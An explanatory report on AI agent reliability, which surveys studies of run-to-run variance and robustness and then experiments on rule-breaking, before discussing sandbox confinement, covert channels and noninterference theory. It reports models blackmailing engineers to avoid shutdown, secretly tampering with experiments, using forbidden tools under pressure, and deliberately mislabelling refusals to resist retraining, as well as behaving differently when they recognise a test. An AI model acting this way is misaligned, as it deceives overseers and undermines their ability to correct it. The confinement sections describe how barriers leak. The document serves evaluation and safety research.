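Suppose two agents each solve 50 of 100 tasks in an average run. The first always solves the same 50, while the second has an even chance on every task. A single run cannot distinguish them. Over five runs, however, the second agent solves about 97 tasks at least once but only about 3 every time, while the first still solves only its original 50.

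Real agents fall somewhere in between. The agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4 percent of tasks on a single try. Over five tries, it solved 52.9 percent at least once and 15.5 percent every time. If its chance had been 34.4 percent on every task, the five-try figures would have been 88 percent and 0.5 percent. It must therefore have solved some tasks almost every time, others almost never, and the rest only some of the time.

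One success may be enough for a programmer who can check the result and try again, but an agent that works unattended where one failure can do damage has to succeed every time.

### Changes to tools, errors and files

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared repeated runs with deliberate changes to an agent's surroundings. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. In one condition, they injected tool failures, such as time-outs and error messages, with a probability of 20 percent. In another, they changed the names of tool parameters and the format of dates and data. In a third, they reworded the instructions in five ways.

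Rabanser and colleagues divided the success rate under each condition by the rate under normal conditions, counting any improvement as no change. Most models scored close to the maximum under tool failures and changed formats. Rewording the instructions had a larger effect, which varied widely between models. The researchers find this counterintuitive, since the agents handled real technical faults better than a rewording of the same request.

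Like any task score, this ratio would miss an agent that got round a broken tool by a forbidden route.

The files that an agent works on can also change while the task stays the same. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, rewrote the code around a fault so that it looked different but behaved the same. They renamed variables, swapped the two branches of a condition and inserted code that never runs, some of it using terms from the fault report as decoys. They repeated runs on both the original and the altered code to separate the effect from chance. Across 16 combinations of four models, two scaffolds and two benchmarks, success fell by at most 6.7 points, and the drop was statistically significant in six.

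A few tasks accounted for most of the drop. The agents also took up to 10 percent more steps on the altered code, with 23 percent higher token costs, sometimes when their success rate barely changed. Robustness depended on the scaffold as well as the model. Qwen 3.6-27B was among the steadiest models with one scaffold on one benchmark and the most easily disturbed with the other scaffold. When Mahmud and colleagues inserted decoys in too many files, agents often noticed the alterations and restored the original code without being asked, so the researchers had to limit the number of files. A success rate would not have revealed this behaviour.

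*RepoMirage* (2026) renames the file that the agent has to repair and puts a folder with the old name in its place, so that the program still works. This is a different kind of test because the change removes useful information, the original file name. A human programmer would probably be slower without it too.

### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Answering correctly every time can be hard even when the questions are easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that people can usually answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four. The questions in a family differ in names, layout or other details, but test the same skill at the same intended difficulty. Each of 18 models answered every question six times without tools. From these answers, the paper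 estimates how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | One try | Same question, at least one of four tries | Same question, all four tries | Whole family, all sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 80.7% | 49.7% |
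| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 90.9% | 75.8% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1% | 91.9% | 81.7% | 56.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than 7 points apart on a single try but 29 points apart when every answer has to be right. The gap widens partly because one error among 16 answers fails the whole family. Refusals to answer harmless questions also lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 4 points.

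GPT-6.2 Astra hardly changes its answer when it sees the same question again. It answers correctly 97.8 percent of the time. If its errors were random, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row only 70 percent of the time. The actual figure is 92.4 percent because its errors cluster on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from 100 percent comes from questions that a model always fails, and half from answers that change between runs.

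Different models often get the same question in a family wrong. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, but models made few errors on the other three questions. The researchers had checked that family and judged its questions equivalent. The change that produced the difficult variant probably added a difficulty that people do not notice.

The exam is not a sample of everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly, and 73 percent of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. Individual human raters, working without tools, got 90.8 percent of the original questions right. The researchers did not ask them to repeat the questions, so the last column has no human figure for comparison.

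### Do newer models vary less?

In each of the three pairs of older and newer versions in the table, the newer one has a smaller gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time, on both repeated and slightly altered questions. When the same question was repeated, the gap shrank from 3.1 to 0.4 points between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 9.2 to 3.8 points between the two Claude Fable versions. Some of the drop follows from higher accuracy, because a model that is right 98 percent of the time has little room to vary.

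Sensitivity to layout also seems to have fallen sharply since 2023, though differences in marking prevent an exact comparison. The evidence that models have become less sensitive to typing errors is weak. Such errors lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 about as much as those of much smaller open models, but both date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

Agents have improved less. Rabanser and colleagues scored an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>, where *p* is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Succeeding in four runs out of five gives a score of 0.36, and succeeding in three out of five gives 0.04. Scores stayed low even for the newest models tested, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways,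 so their approach varies more between runs.

A model's steadiness can also depend on how much reasoning the operator allows. At its lowest effort setting, GPT-6.2 Astra still answered 97.9 percent of the exam's questions correctly at least once in four tries, the same as before. But the share it got right all four times fell from 97.5 to 90.7 percent, and the share of families with 16 correct answers fell from 92.4 to 74.3 percent. Gemini 4 Neon was equally steady at low and high effort.

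## Which changes make models break rules?

A change that makes a model answer a question wrongly may not affect whether it obeys a rule. To study rule-breaking, researchers build a scenario in which a model can act against its instructions, vary the details, and count how often it does so. As before, a small change is one that a designer would expect to make no difference. For comparison, the experiments also include changes that anyone would expect to matter, such as a threat to replace the model.

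### Twelve factors in eleven scenarios

The largest experiment of this kind is *Propensity Inference*, which AISI published in April 2026. It covers 628,653 runs by 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one scenario, the model sorts messages for a chief executive and can hide one that recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it reviews security alerts and can fail to report that an AI has tried to copy itself out of the company's systems. In a third, a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of processors, and the model can fail to send it. GPT-5 judged each run against a written description of the specific act.

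The researchers varied 12 factors. They call a factor strategic if it affects what a model pursuing a goal would gain or risk by breaking the rule. This distinction comes from the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that almost any goal gives an intelligent agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the instructions give the model a goal | Instructions to avoid actions that people would not want |
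| Whether that goal conflicts with what people want | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| Whether someone plans to replace or restrict the model | Instructions on how to reason about the task |
| Whether people will review its actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether breaking the rule would achieve anything | The date on which the scenario takes place |
| Whether people can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting | The label that marks off this reasoning |

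The researchers describe the division as a judgement call. An instruction to consult people, for example, changes what counts as obedience but not the incentives.

### Separating the effects

For each run, software drew a value for every factor at random, independently of the others. Runs with a goal conflict therefore had, on average, the same mix of dates, threats and instructions as runs without one, so a consistent difference between the two groups can be put down to the conflict. The researchers estimated all 12 effects together with a logistic regression:

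*P*(unsanctioned action) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(*b* + *c*<sub>1</sub> + … + *c*<sub>12</sub>)</sup>)

Here *b* sets the starting rate for one model in one scenario, and each *c* is one factor's contribution. Adding a factor's *c* to the sum multiplies the odds of an unsanctioned action by *e*<sup>*c*</sup>, the factor's odds ratio.

*How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, UK AISI's summary of the study, reports that giving the model a goal and setting that goal against people's wishes each multiplied the odds of rule-breaking by roughly 1.5. If a model breaks the rule in 5 percent of runs, one of these factors would raise the rate to about 7 percent, and both would raise it to about 11 percent. When these factors clearly affected a particular model in a particular scenario, they increased rule-breaking 92 percent of the time.

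Direct instructions were similarly important. Models broke rules less often when told to avoid unwanted actions or to consult people, and more often when encouraged to act independently. The strategic factors accounted for about half of the variation that the regression explained, and between 30 and 70 percent for most individual models. These shares depend on which 12 factors the researchers chose, so they are weak evidence about models in general.

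Whether the forbidden act would achieve anything had only a small effect on rule-breaking. A model that breaks a rule for the sake of the result should do so less often when the result is out of reach, so the researchers treat the small effect as some evidence against that explanation. But the scenarios often discussed goal conflicts and threats over several paragraphs and conveyed an act's futility more subtly, so the models may not have detected it.

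The regression assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the other factors are. The researchers tested a few combinations of factors for exceptions and found none that were statistically significant. Because they tested so few, the study provides little evidence about changes that matter only in combination, as the outage and the open network did in the story of the sales report.

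### Rewording and relevant details

The researchers also varied details specific to each scenario. Rewording the user's instructions had almost no effect on unsanctioned behaviour, but changing details relevant to the task had large effects. One such detail was the instruction on how serious an incident must be before the model reports it, which changes what the model is supposed to do. Another was whether a security alert reads like an ordinary report or sounds theatrical, which changes how believable the alert is.

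This is direct evidence against the general version of the behaviour claim, because rewording is the kind of change a designer would dismiss. It also agrees with the restarts of Claude Opus 4.7's run, where a notice about permission had a large effect and a registration record had almost none.

Two of the 12 factors in the main experiment, the date and the label around the model's reasoning, were also changes that a designer would ignore. The label had very small effects, though one label had a small but fairly certain effect on the most capable models. Published alignment tests have used that label unusually often, and the researchers suspect that models have learned to act differently when it appears.

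The effect of irrelevant material depended on the model's developer. When a scenario contained more of it, Anthropic's models broke rules more often and Meta's broke them less often. Google's models hardly reacted, and OpenAI's gave mixed results. An operator who tested irrelevant material on one developer's model and then switched to another's could expect the opposite of the real effect.

The choice of scenario mattered far more than any change in wording. In three of the 11 scenarios, the model is an email assistant in the same office setting, but the rule it could break is different. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule in 89 percent of runs in one of these scenarios, but only once in almost 3,000 runs in the other two. GPT-5 never broke the rule in ten of the 11 scenarios, but did so in 30 percent of runs in the other one. Whether a model follows one rule is therefore poor evidence of whether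 it will follow another, even in the same setting.

### When phrasing does matter

Phrasing clearly affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them instead of engaging critically. In *Ask Don't Tell*, another AISI study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each question into ten assertions, some plain, some introduced by "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed to "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to all of them, and two language models scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

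Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Answers to assertions scored higher by 24 percent of the scale, or between 3 and 4 points. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, which counts excessive agreement, because a plain question gives the model less to agree with. Comparisons between assertions don't have this problem. By the study's estimates, changing a plain statement to a stated belief multiplied the odds of a more sycophantic answer by about 2.4, and changing the belief to a conviction multiplied them by only another 1.1.

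The contrast with *Propensity Inference* is smaller than it looks, partly because the rewordings in its scenarios left the request unchanged, whereas replacing a question with "I am convinced" tells the model something new about the user. Sycophancy is also measured by degree, so the score picks up slight shifts, but a slight shift in a model that is far from breaking a rule may not make it break one.

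Dubois and colleagues found that having a model turn the user's assertion into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. UK AISI's *Ask Don't Tell*, a short account of the same study, notes that the experiment used single messages written for the study, on topics without a factually correct answer. Results may differ in longer conversations.

### A permitted tool that always fails

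An obstacle gives an agent a new reason to break a rule. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave agents a task and two simulated tools, each designed to complete it. The instructions forbade one tool and explained the harm it would do. The permitted tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the fault lay in the system behind the tool, not in its own request. The agent could keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

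The agent then received up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure. Depending on the run, they described a closer deadline, growing financial losses, shrinking resources, less oversight, a reward of greater influence, or a threat to replace the agent. Later messages came from more senior people. The benchmark combines 979 scenarios with these six kinds of pressure, which makes 5,874 tasks. The following figures are the percentage of tasks in which an agent used the forbidden tool at least once:

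| Model | No pressure | Full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

The agents used the forbidden tool in almost a fifth of tasks on average, even before anyone put pressure on them. However, the permitted tool failed in every condition, so we cannot tell how much of this the failure caused without a comparison with runs in which the permitted tool worked.

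Agents under pressure also had more chances to break the rule. An agent had up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 more after each of the 12 messages, or 156 in all. GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 4.7 percent of tasks without pressure. If it had the same chance of doing so at each of the 13 stages, it would have used the tool at some point in 1 − 0.953<sup>13</sup>, or about 46.5 percent, of tasks. The measured rate under pressure was 46.1 percent, so repeated chances could account for the whole increase. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives about 39 percent, half the measured rate. The pressure, or the long series of failures, must have made that model more willing to break the rule. Messages that only asked the agent to carry on would help to separate the two explanations.

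For the last column of the table, Sehwag and colleagues replaced the forbidden tool's alarming name with a harmless-sounding one, but left its function and the explicit warning against it unchanged. The average rate rose by 17 points, and o4-mini's almost quadrupled. The models probably didn't break the rule out of ignorance, because models that were asked directly said in over 99 percent of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool.

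This is the best evidence among these experiments that a seemingly minor edit can cause rule-breaking. It fits poorly with AISI's finding on rewording. One possible explanation is that an alarming name acts as a reminder of the warning when the model chooses, and rewording a user's request would not remove that reminder.

More capable models were not clearly more or less likely to break rules. Across the 12 models, the correlation between a general measure of ability and the rate of rule-breaking under pressure was only about 0.10.

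### From blackmail to wrong labels

Many of these designs build on Anthropic's 2025 study of what it called agentic misalignment. In its best-known scenario, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The study varied the model's goal, the threat to replace it, and whether it treated the scenario as real. Goal conflicts and threats of replacement made harmful actions more common, and *Propensity Inference* later found average effects in the same direction. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs, whereas every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a rate of zero.

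A rate of zero is less reassuring if the model recognises the test. In a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic explained that it was withholding the full results for Haiku 4.5 because the model had often stated that it was being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test.

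How a developer gets a model's rate of misconduct to zero on a test also affects whether the good behaviour transfers to other situations. Anthropic trained a model on scenarios very similar to the test, using only responses in which the model had behaved well. The rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to 3 percent when the responses also discussed the values and ethics involved. Training on conversations in which the model advised a user facing an ethical dilemma produced the same improvement with much less data. That training also did better on a separate, broader assessment, where training on scenarios close to the test had brought no improvement.

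Newer models still break rules in other scenarios. Lynch and colleagues ran each model 20 times in a simulated laboratory where it had objected to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 runs. Most of the other models never tampered secretly, but several often blocked or altered the work without permission and told the team about it.

In another of their experiments, a single sentence made most of the difference. A model read a transcript in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label the refusal as compliant or non-compliant with the instruction. The correct answer was always non-compliant. The sentence explained how the developer would use the label. Each of the following figures is the percentage of wrong labels in 90 attempts:

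| Model | "Non-compliant" label would train models not to refuse | No stated use | "Compliant" label would count against the other model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6 | 27.8 | 16.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4 | – | 3.3 |

The sentence should have made no difference, because it changed neither the transcript nor the correct label. Some models wrote in their reasoning that an accurate label would train future models out of behaviour they considered right. Consequences clearly mattered here, unlike in *Propensity Inference*, perhaps because the instructions stated them in one sentence. Models from other developers gave far fewer wrong labels, but the comparison isn't fair because Lynch and colleagues had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

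Clarifying the rules with a stricter definition of non-compliance cut Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6 to 6.7 percent, although the model then often refused to give a label. Offering an explicit option to decline also reduced the rate, to 4.4 percent for Mythos Preview and 16.7 percent for Opus 4.8.

The token limit affected the measured rate of wrong labels. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 50 percent of attempts with a limit of 10,000 tokens and in 74.4 percent with a limit of 32,000, because the lower limit cut off some answers before the model reached its label.

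### Searched-for and ambiguous scenarios

Critics object that researchers find misconduct in such scenarios because they look for it, which is a fair description of the method. In the first drafts of the *Propensity Inference* scenarios, the models typically did nothing wrong, so the researchers revised the scenarios until some misconduct appeared, which sometimes took around a dozen attempts.

Revising a scenario in this way can make a change appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a researcher writes 20 drafts of a scenario, all containing a threat to the model and each with a true misconduct rate of 2 percent. The researcher runs each draft 50 times and keeps the one with the most misconduct, which will probably show three or four cases, or 6 to 8 percent. The researcher then removes the threat and runs that draft again. The rate drops to about 2 percent, and the threat appears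 to have caused the difference, although it had no effect. Researchers call this error circular analysis.

The researchers guarded against this by testing each revision on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. They kept a revision if it raised misconduct across the whole mixture, so the revisions should not have favoured runs with a threat over runs without one. This protection is incomplete because the draws were uneven. For example, three quarters of runs had a goal conflict, so the revisions may have suited those runs better. The researchers do not consider this a major weakness.

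Another objection is that some violations may be innocent. In the scenario about buying processors, Claude models often asked the user to confirm before sending the email, and the judge counted this as failing to send it. In another, many models approved an AI system for release without reading all the evidence, which may have been carelessness. The researchers list four scenarios as especially ambiguous, and these produced about 31 percent of the cases they counted.

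Varying one factor at a time helps to show why a model broke a rule. UK AISI argues that if a clearer instruction stops the behaviour, the original instruction was probably ambiguous. If the behaviour becomes more common when the model's goal conflicts with people's, misalignment is a more likely explanation. AISI concludes in its summary that the earlier examples of misconduct partly reflect genuine misalignment. The paper is rightly more cautious, because a conflict can also give a well-meaning assistant a reason to ask for confirmation.

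The researchers sorted the models into four groups by capability, and the more capable groups seemed more sensitive to goal conflict. But the largest effects came from the Claude 4.5 models in the scenario about processors, where they almost always sent the email unless there was a conflict. When the researchers left out the four ambiguous scenarios, the effects of goals and goal conflict became much smaller in the two most capable groups, while most other effects hardly changed. The evidence that capable models break more rules when their goals conflict with people's is therefore weak. The newest models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, are also about a year old.

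Comparing factors cannot show how often models break rules in ordinary use. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 20 percent to 27 percent, but a rate of one in a million to only 1.5 in a million. The researchers chose and revised the scenarios to produce misconduct, so the rate in everyday work has to come from other evidence.

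## Why can one small fault defeat confinement?

An agent that breaks a rule can harm outsiders only if it can reach them, so outsiders' safety depends heavily on the barrier around the agent. If the barrier needs many conditions to hold at once, the failure of any one of them can open it. A fault is "small" here if it alters very little of the system, such as one line in a settings file or one physical detail the designers left out of their model.

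### Twenty conditions

Suppose a sandbox confines an agent only if 20 conditions hold, such as that the network setting is correct, the software enforcing it has no serious bugs, and nobody has plugged in a spare cable. If each condition holds with a probability of 99 percent, independently of the others, all 20 hold with a probability of 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82 percent, so almost one sandbox in five would have a gap. For the whole sandbox to be 99 percent reliable, each condition could fail only about once in 2,000 cases.

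If one of the 20 conditions has only an 80 percent chance of holding, the probability that all 20 hold drops to 66 percent. Even if the other 19 were certain to hold, the barrier would be only as reliable as the weak condition, at 80 percent. Improving just that condition to 99 percent would bring the total back to 82 percent.

Real faults are often not independent. If no two conditions ever failed in the same sandbox, the 1 percent risks would add up to 20 percent, leaving 80 percent of sandboxes sound. If all 20 always failed together, perhaps because one careless administrator set everything up, 99 percent would be sound, but the rest would have no working safeguard. The multiplication also applies only when every condition is necessary, so a second barrier that still holds after the first has failed improves the odds.

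As in the sales-report story, a gap does no harm until the agent looks outside. If the agent looks outside in 20 percent of outages and always finds a gap when there is one, about 3.6 percent of sandboxes fail at the first outage. But a wrong setting stays wrong until someone corrects it, and the agent gets another chance at every outage. After 20 outages, there is about a 99 percent chance that the agent has looked outside at least once, so nearly all the sandboxes with a gap have failed.

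Some of the conditions for confinement depend on how people behave. Bishop (2004), in *An Overview of Computer Security*, calls human beings the weakest link in the security mechanisms of any system. Babcock and colleagues warn that even when a computer is physically disconnected from every network, developers may create unintended connections to get around technical problems.

### Channels that nobody intended

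The calculation covers only the conditions that the designer has listed. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) explains why that list is uncertain. He imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Confinement has to work for any program, including a malicious one. Unlike poor work, a leak usually leaves no evidence in the program's results.

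Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds. A program can use storage that someone outside can also read. It can hide information in a legitimate message, such as the bill for its services. Or it can use a covert channel, which nobody meant to carry information, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is. In principle, anything the program can influence and an outsider can observe may serve as a channel. Weakening the effect slows the channel without closing it, because a suitable code can reliably carry a message through any effect larger than zero.

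Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson considers this impractical. He proposes instead to list every channel and block each one. He argues that the number of channels is finite, but doubts that there is a rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. His own examples cover the possibilities he could think of. A designer who blocks every channel on the list may therefore still have missed one that isn't on it.

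Blocking known channels also reduces performance. Lampson notes that it may require slowing the program down, and that limiting how much a channel can carry has less impact than closing it. In a 1975 reply quoted by Portland State University (2007), Steven Lipner wrote that closing covert channels seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". Programs that share a processor and memory can affect one another's speed, but sharing makes computers economical.

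Lampson was concerned with information getting out, but confining an AI agent also requires limiting what the agent does. An agent can do little through a covert channel, because the channel may be very slow and someone outside has to be looking for the signal. An ordinary network connection left open by mistake, as in the misconfigured tests of 2026, is faster and doesn't need anyone watching for a signal, because machines on the internet respond to requests from unknown senders.

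### What one user can learn about another

A precise definition of "no leak" can avoid listing channels one by one. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed noninterference, which requires that what one group of users does has no effect on what another group sees. Let *w* be any sequence of commands from all users, and let *w*∖*G* be the same sequence without the commands of group *G*. Let *V*(*w*, *u*) be what user *u* sees after the sequence *w*. Group *G* does not interfere with *u* if, for every possible *w*,

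*V*(*w*, *u*) = *V*(*w*∖*G*, *u*)

UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026) illustrates this with a machine that stores two bits, one for Heidi, who handles secrets, and one for Lucy, who does not. In a simplified version, the only command is "flip", which changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Lucy's bit starts at 1, and she sees it after each of her own commands. The table compares a machine where every flip changes both bits with one where a flip changes only the bit of the user who gave the command.

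| Commands | Lucy sees, if a flip changes both bits | Lucy sees, if a flip changes only the user's own bit |
|---|---|---|
| Heidi flips, then Lucy flips | 1 | 0 |
| Lucy flips | 0 | 0 |

On the first machine, deleting Heidi's command changes what Lucy sees, so Heidi interferes with her. On the second, Lucy's bit depends only on how many times she has flipped it, so noninterference holds for every sequence of commands.

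A change to the screen is enough to break noninterference. Suppose the second machine displays Lucy's bit at the start and after every command, including Heidi's. UC Davis' *Lecture 13, April 27* (2026) works through such a case with six commands, two of them from Heidi, the user with secrets. Lucy sees seven digits, but would have seen only five without Heidi's commands. Noninterference fails because Lucy can tell that someone else is active, but a weaker property called deducible security still holds because she cannot work out what the secret commands were.

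The definition covers every channel inside the model of the system, including channels nobody has thought of, but nothing outside the model. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the model includes everything the system shows to its users, and they set aside whatever users learn in other ways. They also leave out how the system checks who its users are and stays secure when parts of it fail.

### Why one log is not enough

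A tester cannot check noninterference by reading the log of a single run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of rule. The first kind, a trace property, applies separately to each trace, which is the record of one run. For example, a rule may forbid a program to write to the network after it has read a file, and a single log can reveal a violation. A trace property is a set *P* of permitted runs, and a system with the set of possible runs *T* satisfies it if *T* ⊆ *P*.

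Noninterference is a rule about how a system's runs relate to one another. If Lucy sees a 1, you can't tell from the log of that run whether she would have seen a 0 without Heidi's command. This kind of rule is a hyperproperty, which is a set **H** of permitted systems, each represented by the set *T* of all its possible runs. A system satisfies the rule if *T* ∈ **H**.

A clean log cannot prove that a system will obey a rule in all future runs. Rules differ in how many logs it takes to expose a violation. Observational determinism, a strict form of noninterference, requires that any two runs that look the same to an ordinary user at the start continue to look the same to that user, so two logs can be enough. If the rule is that a system must never reveal all *k* parts of a divided secret, even across separate runs, it may take *k* logs. Generalized noninterference, which allows for unpredictable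 choices, requires that certain runs be possible. No finite number of logs can show that it has been violated, because a missing run might still occur.

Suppose the agent from the sales-report story reads a confidential price list and then writes a public summary. The log records both steps but not whether the price list influenced the summary. To find out, a tester would have to repeat the task with a different price list and compare the results. Since an agent's text varies even when nothing has changed, the tester would need many runs with each list, and could still miss a weak influence.

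A mathematical proof can cover all runs without comparing them pair by pair. For systems without random choices, the unwinding theorem taught in UC Davis' course reduces the proof to checking three conditions on single steps. What Lucy sees may depend only on the part of the system she is allowed to observe. Commands that must not affect her must leave that part unchanged. If two states look the same to her, they must still look the same after the same command is run in both. If these conditions hold at every step, noninterference holds for command sequences of any length. According to the course, such a proof covers only the design, and the finished system may still be insecure because of faults in its implementation or operation.

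### Filling in the details

Programmers often start with a specification that leaves some choices open and then settle them one by one, a process called refinement. Refinement preserves trace properties, because if no permitted run breaks the rule, a program that can produce only some of those runs cannot break it either. But some forms of noninterference can hold for a specification and fail for a program that refines it.

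Clarkson and Schneider describe a system whose specification allows it to output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Both 0 and 1 are possible whatever the secret is, so an observer who sees a 1 cannot be sure what the secret is. A programmer then implements the system so that it always outputs the secret bit. The specification permits that output, but the program reveals the secret every time.

The original system was secure only if we ignore probabilities and require just that the same outputs be possible for either secret. If it chose among its three options with equal probability, it would output a 1 two thirds of the time when the secret was 1 and one third of the time when it was 0. An observer of many outputs could therefore work out the secret even before the refinement.

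Refinement is safe for any property that still holds after some of a system's possible runs are removed. Observational determinism is one of these, because removing runs cannot create a new pair that looks different to the ordinary user. Morgan (2006), in *The Shadow Knows*, instead restricts refinement itself. His method tracks every value the secret could still have from the observer's point of view. A programmer may settle a choice only if doing so rules out no more of those values than the specification would. Always outputting the secret bit would leave just one possible value, so the method forbids it.

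### Joining secure parts

Connecting two secure systems can produce an insecure one. An example from UC Davis uses three programs, Louie, Dewey and Hughie. Each is secure on its own, because Louie and Dewey receive no secret information, and Hughie reads a secret bit but publishes nothing.

Now suppose that Louie and Dewey send messages to Hughie, each through a mailbox that holds one message. Each has to send two messages before publishing a digit, which is always 0 for Louie and 1 for Dewey. Neither can send the second message until Hughie has removed the first. If the secret bit is 0, Hughie empties Louie's mailbox, and Louie publishes a 0 while Dewey is still waiting. If the secret bit is 1, Hughie empties Dewey's mailbox, and Dewey publishes a 1, so in both cases the published digit matches the secret bit.

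When a full mailbox makes a sender wait, the end of the wait carries information back to the sender, even though a diagram of the system would show messages travelling only towards Hughie. If mailboxes never filled up, neither sender would have to wait, and this leak would disappear. The security of the whole system therefore depends on the size of a mailbox, which a designer might easily regard as a question of speed.

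Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that joining systems without feedback, so that information travels between them in only one direction, preserves noninterference. They also gave a method for joining systems with feedback. UC Davis states one condition for doing this, which allows a secret output to feed into another component as long as it arrives after the next public input or output. Another solution is to require each part to be restrictive, which is a stronger property. Roughly, a system is restrictive if secret activity just before a public input makes no difference to the public response. Joining two restrictive systems always gives a restrictive system.

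McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found a similar pattern for a wider family of security properties. Placing systems side by side or in sequence generally preserved these properties, but feedback generally did not. Separability, the strongest of these properties, holds under feedback, but it is also the most limiting because it allows no influence between secret and public activity in either direction.

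This problem also affects several practical security tools. They enforce a form of noninterference that Rafnsson and Sabelfeld examine in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*. It allows secrets to affect whether a program's public work makes progress, much as Hughie's secret determined who had to wait. Two programs that meet this standard can leak secrets when they run side by side and both keep getting turns. A stricter version that forbids leaks through progress still holds when programs are combined this way.

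An AI agent contains feedback by design, because the result of every action becomes part of its next input. Reviewing the model, its tools and its network separately therefore cannot establish that the combination is confined. The theorems imply that somebody has to analyse the whole system, not that every such combination leaks.

### Circuits that used what the designers left out

All these proofs concern a model of a system, and the physical system has features the model omits. In two well-known experiments with evolved electronics, a search process used such features.

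Adrian Thompson describes the earlier experiment in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. In 1996, he used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip. The algorithm tried many designs on the chip itself, kept those that scored best, varied them and repeated the process. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the algorithm took thousands of generations to produce a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one, without a clock or external components.

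The circuit occupied an area of 10 by 10 cells. Some of these cells had no visible connection to the working part of the circuit, but the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. It also performed worse on a different area of the same chip, and it was reliable only in about the temperature range in which it had evolved. The algorithm's solution relied on that particular piece of silicon's physical properties, which digital designers normally ignore.

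Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported the other case in 2002. They were evolving a circuit to generate a regular oscillation. Some of the successful circuits instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers and amplified them, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Bird and Layzell had treated the circuit as separate from the other equipment in the room, but the scoring did not require it to be.

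The analogy with AI is strongest for training. Reinforcement learning also selects behaviour by its results, so a bug that raises the reward in a training environment may shape what the model learns, even if the model has no intention of escaping.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about a finished model in a sandbox. The circuits came to depend on physical details because the algorithm tested thousands of generations on real hardware, whereas nobody selects a deployed model for its ability to exploit one machine. Thompson had also lifted the usual design rules to see what evolution would produce. Neither experiment tested a barrier. The circuits' dependence on their surroundings also made them fragile, and a behaviour that relies on a quirk of one machine may fail on the next.

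### What undecidability rules out

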